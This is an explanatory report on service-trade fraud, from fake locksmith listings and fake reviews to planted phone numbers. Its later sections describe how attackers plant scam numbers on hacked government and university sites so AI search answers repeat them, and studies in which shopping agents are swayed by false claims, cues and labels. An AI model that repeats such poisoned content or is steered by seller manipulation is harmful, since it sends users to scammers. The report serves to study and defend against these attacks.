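On 19 March 2025, Google sued Yaniv Asayag, who owns Eagle Locksmith and Eagle Services in Beltsville, Maryland, and two unnamed defendants in federal court in northern California. Google alleged that over two years Asayag had created listings for nonexistent businesses and supported them with reviews from invented people. It also accused him of selling third parties information about the consumers who responded, according to the court filing quoted in Locksmith Ledger's *Is Google Finally Taking Some Action?*. The listings were aimed at people who needed urgent help, such as a locksmith or a tow truck, the International Business Times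 reported. They also covered a less urgent service, the cleaning of heating and air-conditioning systems.

The case began when a business in Texas told Google that an unlicensed locksmith was impersonating it on Maps. The resulting investigation led Google to remove more than 10,000 listings. CBS News described Asayag as one man within a wider network, so the listings should not all be attributed to him. Google said the network worked with agents around the world and sold fake profiles and fake reviews. One alleged member had advertised five-star reviews in several Facebook groups.

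Halimah DeLaine Prado, Google's general counsel, said some customers reached scammers by calling the number on a fake listing. Others, she said, called a real company, but a lead-generation service intercepted the call and sent it to the scammers. How the interception worked is unclear. If it happened after the customer dialled, checking the number against the company's own website would not have prevented it.

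DeLaine Prado advised people to check that a company's web address and phone number match the business as advertised. This check helps against a hijacked listing, but much less against an invented business, because the scammer can put the same number on the listing and the website.

Google sued for breach of contract, according to the docket on PacerMonitor (2025), a website that tracks court cases. The court scheduled a first case conference for 17 June 2025, but no judgment or settlement appears to have been reported. Google said it would donate any damages to organizations that fight scams, so customers who overpaid a locksmith would have to recover their money some other way.

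### Earlier cases against locksmith networks

The scheme also works without the internet. In 2006, Chicago fined Price Line Locksmiths, a New York company, after several complaints. In one case, a mugger had taken an elderly couple's house keys, and they found what looked like a nearby locksmith in the telephone book. The worker arrived two hours later, pulled all the locks out of the doors and then told them that new ones would cost $986, which they paid. The latest round of fines came to $1,500 (Pallasch, 2006, *N.Y. locksmith firm fined*), less than two bills of that size.

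The best-documented criminal case concerns Dependable Locks, a company in Clearwater, Florida, that managed locksmiths across the country. Missouri's attorney general sued it in April 2009 for seven violations of state law, accusing it of gouging customers for about a year. *Missouri Attorney General Says Locksmith Has Gouged Customers* (2009) reports that he asked for $1,000 per violation for each victim and an order barring the company from doing business in the state. That spring, the Utah broadcaster KSL tested the company with a hidden camera and found that its workers doubled or tripled the phone quote on site.

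Federal agents raided the Clearwater office in November 2009 and arrested the two owners and a third man in Missouri. Ynet's *US* reported that the authorities suspected them of telling employees to threaten customers into paying more than the agreed price. According to an affidavit quoted in Riverfront Times' *Israeli Locksmith Ring Charged with Fraud; Group Operated in Missouri and Florida*, technicians typically split the proceeds with the company 50/50 or 60/40 and sent its share to Clearwater in money orders. The man in Missouri also faced a charge of arranging transactions to avoid federal reporting rules.

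In February 2011, prosecutors announced a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one. It accused the owners of a scheme to overcharge customers and of employing and harbouring workers who were in the country illegally, according to the press release in *Locksmith Scammers Caught and Indicted* (2011). Press reports of the case's outcome are hard to find.

Minnesota's attorney general has also permanently banned two locksmith companies, one from Florida and one from New York, from operating in the state. These actions did not end the trade. Five years after the indictment, John Ware, a federal prosecutor in St. Louis, told Segal that lead-generating locksmiths had people "in every large and midsize city in the United States".

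### Why emergency trades

Google calls emergency trades "duress verticals", and duress is a large part of why scams work in them. Someone locked out in the cold wants the first locksmith who can come. The Ohio attorney general pointed out that people in this position may not have the time or energy to research a company's reputation.

Once the worker has arrived, a customer who refuses him has to find another locksmith, wait again and perhaps pay a call-out charge anyway. The worker can therefore raise the price by roughly what the customer would pay to avoid that delay before it makes sense to send him away. If he has already drilled or removed the lock, as in Chicago, the customer's position is even weaker.

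Most people also hire a locksmith too rarely to know what opening a jammed door usually costs, so they may not recognise an inflated price. Because the customer probably won't need a locksmith again for years, the worker loses little future business by overcharging. If the listing collects bad reviews, the operator can abandon the name and start again under another.

The lack of repeat customers may matter less than it seems. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2023) cites an undercover study of car mechanics by Schneider (2012), which found hardly any evidence that concern for reputation changed what the mechanics did or charged. Garages do have repeat customers, so the prospect of return business may be a weak restraint even where it exists.

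Segal found the same scheme as in locksmithing in garage-door repair, carpet cleaning, removals and home security. A trade association for garage-door manufacturers told its members that the locksmith and garage-door schemes were "identical in many respects" (DASMA's *New York Times exposes Bad Bob locksmiths* (2016)). Carpet cleaning is seldom urgent, so the scheme can't depend on urgency. In all these trades, a stranger comes to the house to do work whose price and quality the customer finds hard to judge.

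A booking agent could remove some of these disadvantages. It can search quickly at any hour, and a company that handles thousands of locksmith bookings could learn normal prices and record which firms overcharged. But the company would have to collect the final bills to do this, and the agent still couldn't inspect the lock.

### Work the customer cannot judge

Economists call a service a credence good when the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. The buyer can judge a search good, such as a chair, before paying for it, and an experience good, such as a meal, after trying it. With a credence good, the buyer may never find out whether the work was necessary. A locksmith's customer can see that the door is open but can't tell whether the locksmith could have opened it without drilling the lock.

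A dishonest seller can exploit this in different ways:

- **Overtreatment** means doing more than the job requires, such as drilling and replacing a lock that a skilled worker could have opened undamaged.
- **Undertreatment** means doing too little to solve the problem, as with the Minnesota customer's pump.
- **Overcharging** means billing for something the seller did not provide, such as a new part when the worker only cleaned the old one.

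These frauds are hard to measure from complaints because customers who don't discover them don't complain. Researchers instead break something in a known way, so that they know what an honest repair involves, and take it to businesses that don't know they are in an experiment.

In an experiment published in 2016, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter took computers with the same fault to repair shops. The average repair cost about €70 when the customer said nothing about insurance. When the shop heard that an insurer would reimburse the bill, the price rose by more than 80%, to more than €125. Most of the increase came from unnecessary parts and inflated working time. In a survey, repair shops mainly attributed the higher bills to insured customers caring less about keeping the cost down.

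Their 2023 paper tested whether customers could protect themselves by finding out more. Between November 2015 and July 2016, helpers took laptops to 119 repair shops in five German cities. The researchers had slightly loosened the memory modules so the laptops would not start. A repairer only had to open the case and push the modules back in. Before each visit, the shop received one of five randomly assigned emails, and the helpers did not know which one.

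| What the customer's email added | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | €38.21 |
| A correct guess that the memory was at fault | €44.85 |
| An instruction to go ahead if the repair cost less than €50 | €47.09 |
| A wrong guess that the main board was at fault | €84.50 |
| An instruction to go ahead if the repair cost less than €200 | €86.86 |

A correct guess or a low limit did not lower the bill, and about a third of the shops given the €50 limit charged more than that. A wrong guess or a high limit roughly doubled the bill. One €450 bill raised the average for the wrong guess, but without it the average was still €67.10.

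The wrong guess should not have made the work take longer. When the researchers later surveyed 30 shops, 28 said the fault was easy or very easy to diagnose, and 26 said a wrong guess would probably or certainly not add to the repair time. In their own descriptions of the work, shops claimed repairs unrelated to the loose memory more often after a wrong guess or high limit (10 of 46 cases) than otherwise (5 of 71).

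Kerschbamer and colleagues also estimated that roughly 40% of shops overcharged even when the customer added nothing, because 42% of them billed more than the average diagnosis fee of €36.47. That estimate is weak, because about half the shops could have billed more than the average fee even if every shop had charged exactly its own fee. The average bill was also only about €2 higher than the average fee. Comparing results between the emails gives better evidence, because each shop's email was chosen at random.

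The result for price limits matters for booking agents because a user might naturally say "Go ahead if it's under €200", and an agent that repeats this to the seller may raise the bill. In *Repairing the Damage*, Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer found a similar effect in quotes from garages. An agent could keep the limit to itself and use it only to decide whether to accept.

Telling the seller about a rival's opinion doesn't seem to help either. *On the value of second opinions* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2021), another German experiment on computer repairs, found that mentioning a visit to another expert neither lowered the average price nor raised the share of successful repairs. Shops may have assumed that a customer who had already been elsewhere was tired of searching and would accept the next offer.

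Repair shops with better ratings charged less for the same repair. In spring 2017, Kerschbamer and colleagues took laptops with the same fault to 58 shops in Berlin, all of which fixed them. Shops in the lower half of the sample by rating charged €59.52 on average, and those in the upper half charged €43.48. The difference only just reached statistical significance, but the researchers had predicted its direction from their earlier results. The result is a little surprising because reviewers could not have known whether a repair was necessary. Their star ratings depended heavily on whether the staff were friendly and the repair worked, so shops that treated customers well in visible ways also seem to have cheated them less.

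Yelp's software separates reviews it recommends from those it considers less reliable. Shops with more positive recommended reviews charged less, but shops with more positive reviews that Yelp did not recommend charged more. The reviews it did not recommend made up 77% of the Yelp total and were more favourable on average. A customer or an agent that counted every five-star review equally could therefore choose one of the more expensive shops.

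## Manipulated rankings, fake reviews and planted phone numbers

Fraudsters, and many otherwise ordinary firms, also reach people who are searching by pushing real listings up the results, buying praise for them, or putting their own phone numbers next to another company's name.

### Where search optimization becomes abuse

Most SEO is honest. A locksmith who lists her real opening hours, describes the locks she fits and asks customers for reviews is doing SEO, and she makes search results more useful. SEO becomes abusive when it relies on deception, such as a false name, a page that imitates another company's, or reviews by people who were never customers.

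The mildest common abuse is to stuff search terms into a business name. Google's rules require a listing to use the firm's real-world name, but a firm called Smith & Sons can enter itself as "Smith & Sons 24 Hour Emergency Locksmith". Google compares the name with the search, so the longer version seems more relevant. Local-search specialists surveyed by the company Whitespark have repeatedly ranked search terms in the business name among the factors that most affect map rankings. A firm that does this may still be good at its job, but it pushes honest rivals down the list and gives them a reason to copy it. The extra words may also directly influence which firm an agent chooses.

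Doorway pages take more work, because someone has to build many pages, each aimed at a slightly different search, that all lead the visitor to the same place. Google's rules allow a plumber to publish a useful page about each of the three towns he serves, but not 300 copies of one page with only the name of the town changed.

In 2025, the security firm CYJAX found a network that worked in much the same way, except that its pages led to a phone line. Woodard (2025), in *Engine Fault*, counted 154 web addresses posing as support pages for 14 airlines, including KLM, Delta and Lufthansa. Each airline's site had a front page linking to ten fake help pages. The pages were plain text, full of phrases that a stranded passenger might type. Every site gave the same phone number, which one page repeated nine times. The domains could not receive email, so Woodard concluded that the operator wanted only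 calls.

The pages linked to one another because links help a page rank. An older campaign against customers of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, used code to label its pages as lists of frequently asked questions. Google can show answers from such lists directly in its results, so a searcher might read the false number without seeing the site it came from.

A new site has little standing with search engines, so fraudsters can publish on an established site instead. Sometimes the owner agrees, as when a newspaper lets an outside company run a coupon section under its web address. Google has treated this as spam since 2024 if the main purpose is to exploit the host's ranking. Fraudsters also post on sites that accept contributions from anyone, or hack a site and add pages without the owner's knowledge.

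Rijo (2026), in *Explaining poisoned SERP*, calls any search results page "poisoned" if malware, phishing or scam pages reach visible positions on it. His definition includes fraudulent advertisements, which don't require manipulating rankings. Leff, in *Google Search Is Tricking Passengers Into Using Costly Scam Agencies*, reports that travel agencies have bought Google ads that make their own phone numbers look like an airline's.

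### What a fake review is worth

In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2016), the economist Michael Luca estimated that an extra Yelp star raised a Seattle restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9%. Yelp rounds average ratings to the nearest half star, so a restaurant averaging 3.24 shows three stars and one averaging 3.26 shows three and a half, though their customers liked them almost equally. Luca compared restaurants on either side of such thresholds. The effect came from independent restaurants, and he found no measurable gain for chains, whose customers already know what to expect.

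Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied which restaurants use fake reviews. They collected 316,415 Yelp reviews of 3,625 restaurants in the Boston area. Nobody had labelled the fakes, so they used the reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious, about 16% of the total, as a stand-in. Restaurants with few reviews, or with recent bad ones, had more suspicious five-star reviews, while chains had fewer. When a restaurant faced more competition from independents serving similar food, it had more suspicious one- and two-star reviews, which suggests that some owners were posting fake reviews of nearby competitors.

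The filter removes some genuine reviews and misses some fakes, so the 16% is not a fraud rate. The filter might also be more likely to remove reviews from new Yelp users, who could be more common among the customers of little-known restaurants. Luca and Zervas therefore checked their results against businesses that Yelp had caught trying to buy reviews in a sting operation, and found a similar pattern. The pattern fits fake listings well, since a newly invented locksmith has no reviews and no reputation to lose.

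One possible remedy is to accept reviews only from people who have paid. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared hotel ratings on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, where only people who had booked through the site could. On TripAdvisor, hotels with more to gain from cheating had a larger share of five-star reviews than on Expedia, and their neighbours had more bad ones. Requiring a booking seems to have made faking reviews expensive enough to discourage it.

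*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) is a study of private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. A reviewer bought the product on Amazon at full price, posted a five-star review, and received a refund from the seller outside Amazon, sometimes with a small commission. Because the purchase was real, the "verified purchase" label was accurate, but other shoppers couldn't use it to judge whether the review was honest.

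The arrangement costs the seller less than the refund, because the seller also receives most of what the buyer paid. Suppose a $25 product costs $8 to make and deliver, and Amazon keeps 15% of the price. The seller receives $21.25 from the sale and refunds $25, so the review costs $3.75 plus the $8 product, or $11.75 before any commission. The fake purchase also counts as a sale, which may help the product's ranking.

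Over about nine months in 2019 and 2020, the researchers identified roughly 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers in these groups, and tracked their ratings, reviews and sales ranks alongside those of competing products. Ratings and sales rose while a seller was buying reviews, but the gains faded within about a month after it stopped. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but took more than 100 days on average, and by then the seller had already made the extra sales.

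After sellers stopped buying reviews, their ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that most of them were using fake reviews to sell poor products. Economists have long debated whether fake reviews harm customers, since the maker of a good new product with no ratings might buy a few just to get noticed. If that were the usual case, honest reviews would have kept the ratings high after the buying stopped. The study covers cheap goods on one site, though, and a locksmith's customers may never find out enough to leave a one-star review.

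### Reviews written by machines

Language models can write fake reviews, so people no longer have to. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could tell real product reviews from machine-written ones. They were right 50.8% of the time, which is about chance. They were too suspicious of positive reviews and too trusting of fake negative ones. Language models given the same task did no better, and some did worse, although they made different mistakes. Models have since improved at both judging and writing reviews, so the result may not hold for current ones.

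Software built specifically for detection is reportedly more successful. In 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells such software, classified about 3% of nearly 30,000 reviews of best-selling Amazon products as AI-written. That figure doesn't measure fraud either, because some real customers ask a chatbot to tidy up their complaints, and the recruits in the Facebook groups may write their false praise by hand.

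Review platforms have information that a review's text doesn't contain, such as when the account was created, what else it has reviewed and whether fifty accounts praised the same five businesses. Google, which blocked 292 million reviews on Maps in 2025, can use such signals. A booking agent usually sees only the published reviews, so if one seller commissioned most of them, reading more makes the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

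### A real business with a false number

A planted phone number can deceive even a customer who has chosen well, because the business is real and only the number is false. Fraudsters sometimes plant the number by taking over the business's listing, as with the garage-door firm in Virginia, but they can also do it without controlling the listing.

One way to plant a phone number is to suggest a correction to a business's Google listing. *Don’t trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam* (Ovide, 2024) describes an August 2024 test in which Mike Blumenthal and several collaborators tried to change the number on a listing he controlled, for a business named Illusory Laptop Repair. The third attempt worked, and the whole test took about 22 minutes. Google notified one person connected with the business but not Blumenthal, who owned the account. Google told Ovide that it weighs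 several signals before accepting an edit, including whether multiple users suggest it and whether they have a history of helpful contributions. A group of fraudsters could fake both of these signals over time.

In a newer method, scammers leave a real business's phone number unchanged on Google Maps but add apparently AI-generated pictures to the listing with a false number printed on them, hoping customers will call it. The evidence so far is thin. *Looking For A Business On Google Maps?* (Williams, 2026) relies on a LinkedIn post by an SEO specialist who counted more than 150 suspicious images, and on a May 2026 complaint in Google's help forum about several accounts doing similar things. Neither source shows how many people called the false numbers.

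This trick should fail against an agent that takes the number from the listing's phone field. An agent that works from screenshots, or that reads photographs to learn about a business, would have two numbers in its context and have to pick one. The number in the image might seem more convincing if the image resembled the firm's own sign.

Most of the documented cases involve airlines, banks and other large companies rather than local trades. Airline customers are in a similar position to someone locked out of a flat, because their flight leaves soon, the real phone line is slow, and they expect to pay by card to change a booking. Some of the call centres provide what the caller wants but charge far more than the official fee, while others steal from the caller. Ovide cites a Fortune report about a man who lost $100,000 after calling a number that a Google listing gave for Coinbase.

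### Scam numbers in AI answers

In 2025 these numbers began appearing in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results. Alex Rivlin, a business owner, called a number in an AI Overview to book a shuttle for a Royal Caribbean cruise. He gave his card details, and unauthorized purchases followed, Android Authority reported. Another user found a scam number in an answer about correcting a misspelled name on a Southwest Airlines ticket.

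In India, a customer of the grocery service Swiggy Instamart reached someone who asked them to share their screen and accept a payment request, according to Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray*. The customer later learned that the company offers support only by chat, so any support number that a search returned would have been wrong.

At first it was unclear how the numbers got into the answers. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) repeats Wired's explanation that scammers probably publish them on many obscure sites beside the names of well-known companies. The CYJAX network fits that explanation. Woodard found a Reddit user who had searched for United Airlines' number and got one from Google's AI that also appeared on the fake support pages. The user called, became suspicious when a person answered with no menu or queue, and hung up.

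In December 2025 Aurascape, which sells AI security software, reported that attackers had placed PDFs and pieces of web pages on compromised government and university sites, and had filled YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews with airline names and false phone numbers. They wrote much of this material as short questions and answers, which a language model can easily quote. Aurascape calls this a form of generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of shaping content so that AI systems mention or recommend something.

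When one company's researchers asked an AI assistant for the official Emirates reservations number, it gave them a scam call centre's number. A question about booking with British Airways produced the same number. AI Overviews returned several false numbers for Emirates, along with booking instructions. Even when a system gave the right number, it had sometimes drawn on pages that contained the wrong one. The company believed it had found the first real campaign of this kind, but Woodard had published on the airline network two months earlier.

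Gizmodo tried to reproduce the result but could not. This time Perplexity, the AI search engine that had given a false number in Aurascape's tests, gave no number for Emirates. Its answer noted that the numbers online conflicted and referred the reporter to the airline's website. The company may have fixed the problem, or only this well-publicized example.

The wider problem appears to have continued in 2026. Three Israeli researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, built a system that detected active attacks on 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). They reported thousands of new malicious posts a day on government, academic and social media sites. Some posts used emojis and unusual characters in phone numbers to get past filters, but AI systems could still read the numbers.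 Removing a post did not always help, because AI systems continued to use archived copies.

In October, Couch-Friedman (2026) reported in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* that hackers were adding PDFs to the sites of universities, charities, religious institutions, museums and government bodies, and hiding the files from the sites' administrators. As a result, Google's AI Overview and its conversational search, AI Mode, were presenting scam call centres as the official customer service of major travel companies. Couch-Friedman, who handles complaints from travellers, says she regularly works with people who have lost thousands of dollars after calling a number Google recommended.

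Her main example is Marcia Hannon, who was arranging a trip from Boston to Geneva for six people in their seventies and eighties. Swiss International Air Lines had changed a flight, leaving them too little time to connect in Zurich. The number on their tickets was disconnected. The airline's chat window put Hannon behind 47 other people, and after more than an hour she had not moved up. She searched Google, dialled the number it displayed, and reached someone immediately. He emailed her a card authorization form with the airline's logo, and she signed it. American Express then notified her that it had stopped a suspicious $4,500 charge from an online marketplace unconnected to the airline, even though she had approved the payment.

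Couch-Friedman does not say whether Hannon's number came from an AI answer or an ordinary search result, so the case is weaker evidence about AI Mode than the article's headline implies. It does show how the call centre operates and how a careful person ends up calling it.

### How often it happens

No one has published the share of AI answers that contain a scam number. The closest measurement is *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a test by the marketing agency Seer Interactive. The agency asked seven AI systems 178 questions about companies' phone numbers. The systems supplied a number 91% of the time, and 64% of those numbers matched one on the company's customer service page.

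The other 36% were not all scams, or even all wrong. A large company may have dozens of working numbers, and the agency's own example, the hotel group IHG, had several that probably all reached it. The article also gives individual systems accuracy scores of 68% to 89%. The 64% is lower than all of these scores, so it can't be their average and must measure something different.

When a system cited a page, the phone number it gave appeared on that page 93% of the time. The systems were therefore mostly copying numbers rather than inventing them, so a better model would not solve the problem if its sources stayed the same. Those sources were often weak, with 59% of citations going to third-party sites, including directories and complaint forums.

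Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, tested how readily AI search tools use malicious sites in general. They queried seven tools with the addresses of 100 known harmful websites or with related keywords and questions. They judged 47% of the responses risky, and 34% cited the harmful site directly. In a separate case study, they got tools to accept a phishing site as a company's official one.

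The 47% comes from searches the researchers built around harmful sites, so an ordinary user would encounter far fewer of them. The tools also date from late 2024. The study doesn't cover the method used in the 2026 cases, where hackers added pages to an otherwise harmless domain, because Luo and colleagues removed such sites. Those pages may be harder to catch than the ones they tested, since a blocklist can't ban a university's entire website.

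### Google's response

Google told Wired in response to the earlier cases that its protections were "highly effective at keeping scams out of AI Overviews" and that it was still improving them. It has published no figures to check this against. The Israeli researchers submitted their findings to Google's programme that pays for reports of security flaws, but Google classified misleading AI answers as out of scope, Globes reported. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible", saying that a model's answers vary from one query to the next.

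Google can defend its classification because nobody had broken into its systems. Several of the impersonated companies gave the researchers the same reason for not acting. The companies that know about the problem therefore each have a reason to leave it to someone else, while a university whose site hosts the PDF may not know the file is there.

OpenAI's reason is weaker, because variation between answers explains why Gizmodo could fail to reproduce a false number that other people had seen, but doesn't make the number harmless. If 10,000 people a day ask for an airline's number and one answer in 200 is false, scammers could get up to 50 calls a day, yet an engineer who repeats the question ten times will probably not see the false number.

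### Why the usual checks miss it

A search engine can't call every phone number it finds, so it estimates a page's reliability partly from the site that hosts it. Other institutions have linked to a university's site for decades, and a PDF that a hacker has just uploaded there benefits from some of the site's reputation. But the university earned that reputation through research and teaching, which doesn't make an Emirates phone number in the PDF more likely to be correct.

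A person who opened the PDF might wonder why a museum was publishing an airline's reservations number. An AI answer hides that clue when it gives the number with, at most, a small link to the source. A booking agent receives the web address, but it may treat a government or university domain as a sign that the number is reliable.

Checking a second source doesn't necessarily help, because one attacker can put the same false number in a PDF on a government site, a YouTube description and a Yelp review. An agent that counts matching pages could then find more support for the false number than for the real one, which the airline may publish only once.

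Checking that the business exists is no use at all here, because it does. Swiss has a registered office, aircraft and millions of genuine customers, and none of those facts has any connection to the number on the screen. What matters is whether the number belongs to the business, and different frauds fail different versions of that test:

| Fraud | Does the business exist? | Does the number match its Maps listing? | Does the number match its own website? |
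|---|---|---|---|
| Invented locksmith with its own website | No | Yes | Yes |
| Altered phone number on a real firm's listing | Yes | Yes | No |
| False number in a photo on a real firm's listing | Yes | No | No |
| False number in a PDF on a hacked site | Yes | No, if the listing gives one | No |

The best way to check a real business's phone number is on its own website, provided the agent has found the genuine site. For large companies, the Google Maps listing is a poor substitute. Only 27% of the numbers in Seer Interactive's test matched the company's listing, possibly because listings tend to give corporate rather than customer service lines. An agent that required a match would have rejected nearly three-quarters of the numbers, including many correct ones.

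The company's website doesn't help if it lists no number, as Hannon found with Swiss and as Swiggy Instamart's customers would have found. An agent should then report that it could not find a number it trusted. Its instructions may instead push it to call a number it doesn't trust, because the user asked for a call and the scam line is often the first to answer.

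## How sellers' own claims sway an agent

When an agent chooses between several businesses that could do the job, much of what it reads about each one comes from the business itself. A seller can add a cue (a short persuasive statement such as "best-seller" or "only a few left") to its own listing at almost no cost. Attackers can also plant claims on other people's pages, but a seller can change its own description without hacking or accomplices.

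### From a useful fact to a lie

Some persuasion helps the customer. If a locksmith truthfully advertises that she works all night, an agent searching at eleven at night should take that into account. A slanted fact is also true, but the seller has chosen the wording for its effect. "Nine out of ten customers would hire us again" gives the same information as "one in ten would not". An unsupported claim, such as "the best locksmith in Leeds", offers no evidence. A lie is a statement the seller knows to be false, such as claiming a licence they don't hold.

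One reasonable definition of manipulation is influence that changes the agent's choice without giving the user a better reason for it. This definition covers a lie that decides the choice but not a true and relevant fact. Whether slanted facts and empty praise count depends partly on the agent, because they do no harm if it ignores them.

AI agents don't reliably ignore sellers' praise for their own products. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how agents choose between software tools based on descriptions written by the tools' providers. All five models favoured sales copy over a neutral description, and a warning in the agent's standing instructions changed the behaviour of only one model.

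False claims can work even better. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three models to recommend skincare products from well-known and invented brands. When the specifications were identical, the models chose an invented brand about 4% of the time. That rose to 73% when the brand's description cited a clinical trial that never took place, to 51% when it included invented testimonials or similar claims of popularity, but only to 12% when it claimed the product was scarce.

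An honest company with a real trial could have written the same sentence, so the models could not have identified the lie from its wording alone. If they ignored all such claims, they would also ignore real evidence. Exaggeration sometimes made the lie less effective. Claude Sonnet chose the invented brand 55% of the time when the false evidence was moderate, but only 9% when it was aggressive, so a seller could do better against some models by telling a smaller lie. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed no such drop.

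### What agents weigh

Cues, price, ratings and the order of the results all influence which product an agent picks. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested all four with ABxLab, software that alters a web page before an agent reads it. Each agent opened the pages of two similar products in an online shop and put one in the cart. The researchers used 50 pairs of products and ten added statements, and ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models.

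Most models strongly preferred the higher-rated product. When ratings were equal, most chose by price, and when prices were equal too, cues mattered much more. For GPT-5, adding a cue raised a product's chance of being chosen by 13 percentage points in the original pairs, but by 53 points when price and rating matched. The most effective statement claimed that Wirecutter, a product-review site, had made the product its top pick.

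Thirty people made the same choices between the original pairs. On average across order, rating, price and cues, agents were more easily swayed than people. But a cue alone moved people's choices by 9.9 points, and nine of the 17 models responded less than that, so Cherep and colleagues' conclusion that agents were more easily swayed on every measure does not hold for cues. The researchers did not test people on the matched pairs, where the models' responses were largest.

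When the researchers told six models that the user distrusted expert recommendations, expert endorsements had almost no effect. When they said the user valued expert recommendations highly, the models followed the endorsement almost every time, even if another option had a better price or rating. A user who asks for "a locksmith that experts recommend" may therefore make the agent easier to deceive, since any locksmith can claim a recommendation.

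A platform's label can outweigh anything the seller writes. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents eight products in a mock shop and shuffled their positions, prices, ratings and labels. If an agent would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" label raised that to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, and a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8 or 9%. Sellers therefore have an incentive to put their sales pitch in the product description, where an agent that discounts labelled advertising may still reward it.

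Allouah and colleagues also had an AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, with instructions not to invent features. In three-quarters of cases, the new description made no clear difference. In the rest, the effect could be large, and one phone cover gained almost 24 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average gain was 3 to 6 points, but a seller could probably achieve more by trying many versions and keeping the one that works best.

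Position also mattered, but the best position varied by model. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column of the mock shop, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. In ABxLab, GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the product it viewed first, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to avoid it. Businesses cannot normally choose their place in a list, but the abusive SEO that lifts a fake listing up the results could also make an agent more likely to choose it.

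### What a cue is worth in money

Most of these experiments count how often a model picks the option with the cue. When several cues work nearly every time, that count can't show which is strongest. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) instead measured the strength of cues in money. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, added a cue to one, and then tested that product at prices up to 26% higher. Each product carried the cue equally often, and the one with the cue appeared first in half the trials.

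The cue's price-equivalent (PE) is the smallest price premium at which the model chooses the product carrying the cue half the time. Let S(g) be the share of choices that product wins when it costs a fraction g more than its rival. Then:

PE = inf { g : S(g) ≤ ½ }

Here "inf" means the lowest premium at which the share has fallen to one half. Since Buecheler and colleagues tested only eight price levels, they estimated this premium with a straight line between the two nearest levels. For example, if a product won 55% of choices at a 12% premium and 25% at an 18% premium, its price-equivalent would be 13%.

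The experiment consisted of 113,472 trials on seven models, using headphones and coffee machines as products. The table applies GPT-4o's headphone results to a product whose rival costs $100.

| What the seller's description adds | Chosen when both cost $100 | Price-equivalent | Price at which it wins half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a few left | 95% | 1.6% | $101.60 |
| A neutral factual sentence | About 100% | 2.0% | $102.00 |
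| Popularity claim, tested against a neutral sentence of equal length | At least 95% | 10.6% | $110.60 |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% | $112.90 |
| Recommended by audio experts | At least 95% | 19.8% | $119.80 |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | At least 95% | 21.4% | $121.40 |
| Nine out of ten buyers keep it (the rival's says one in ten returns it) | 72% | 22.3% | $122.30 |

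Six of these conditions won at least 95% of choices at equal price, so a test using only equal prices would show little difference between them. Measured in money, their effects range from $1.60 to $21.40. Suppose a seller charges $110 for headphones when an equivalent pair costs $100. Without a cue, GPT-4o chose the more expensive of two otherwise identical products only about 1% of the time at that premium. With the claim of 10,000 customers, it would choose the $110 pair more than half the time, and the user would pay the extra $10. With "only a few left", the seller would lose most of those sales.

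The return-rate result is the clearest example of a slanted fact. Both descriptions gave the same information, yet GPT-4o accepted a premium of about 22% for the favourable wording. Replacing a percentage with the equivalent fraction, however, had no effect.

A large price-equivalent doesn't always mean the agent has made a mistake. Buecheler and colleagues treated every cue as true, and 100,000 real customers could be a good reason to pay more. GPT-4o's choices also depended on the content of the cues. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9%, compared with 21.6% for one from relevant experts. The danger is that dishonest sellers can make the same claims.

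The price-equivalent also depends on how sensitive the model is to price. If a cue adds *a* to a product's appeal and each extra percentage point of price subtracts *b*, the two cancel out at a premium of *a/b* percent. Halving the model's price sensitivity therefore doubles the price-equivalent, even if the cue is no more persuasive. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing products with strong popularity claims at more than twice the rival's price, largely because price had little effect on its choices. Claude Sonnet favored expert-recommended products when prices were equal, but would accept a premium of only 1.6% for the recommendation.

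These figures are rough. Each category had only six pairs of products, and the price-equivalent of the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10% to more than 26% across pairs of headphones. Order also mattered, since "only a few left" was worth 6.1% when the product came first and 0.9% when it came second. The ranking of the cues is more useful than the exact figures, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and even the ranking may differ on newer models.

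### False credentials in a simulated market

Researchers have tested services less than goods. The closest experiment to hiring a plumber is *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft simulation of Mexican restaurants and home-improvement contractors. AI agents represented both the customers and the businesses. A customer's agent could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

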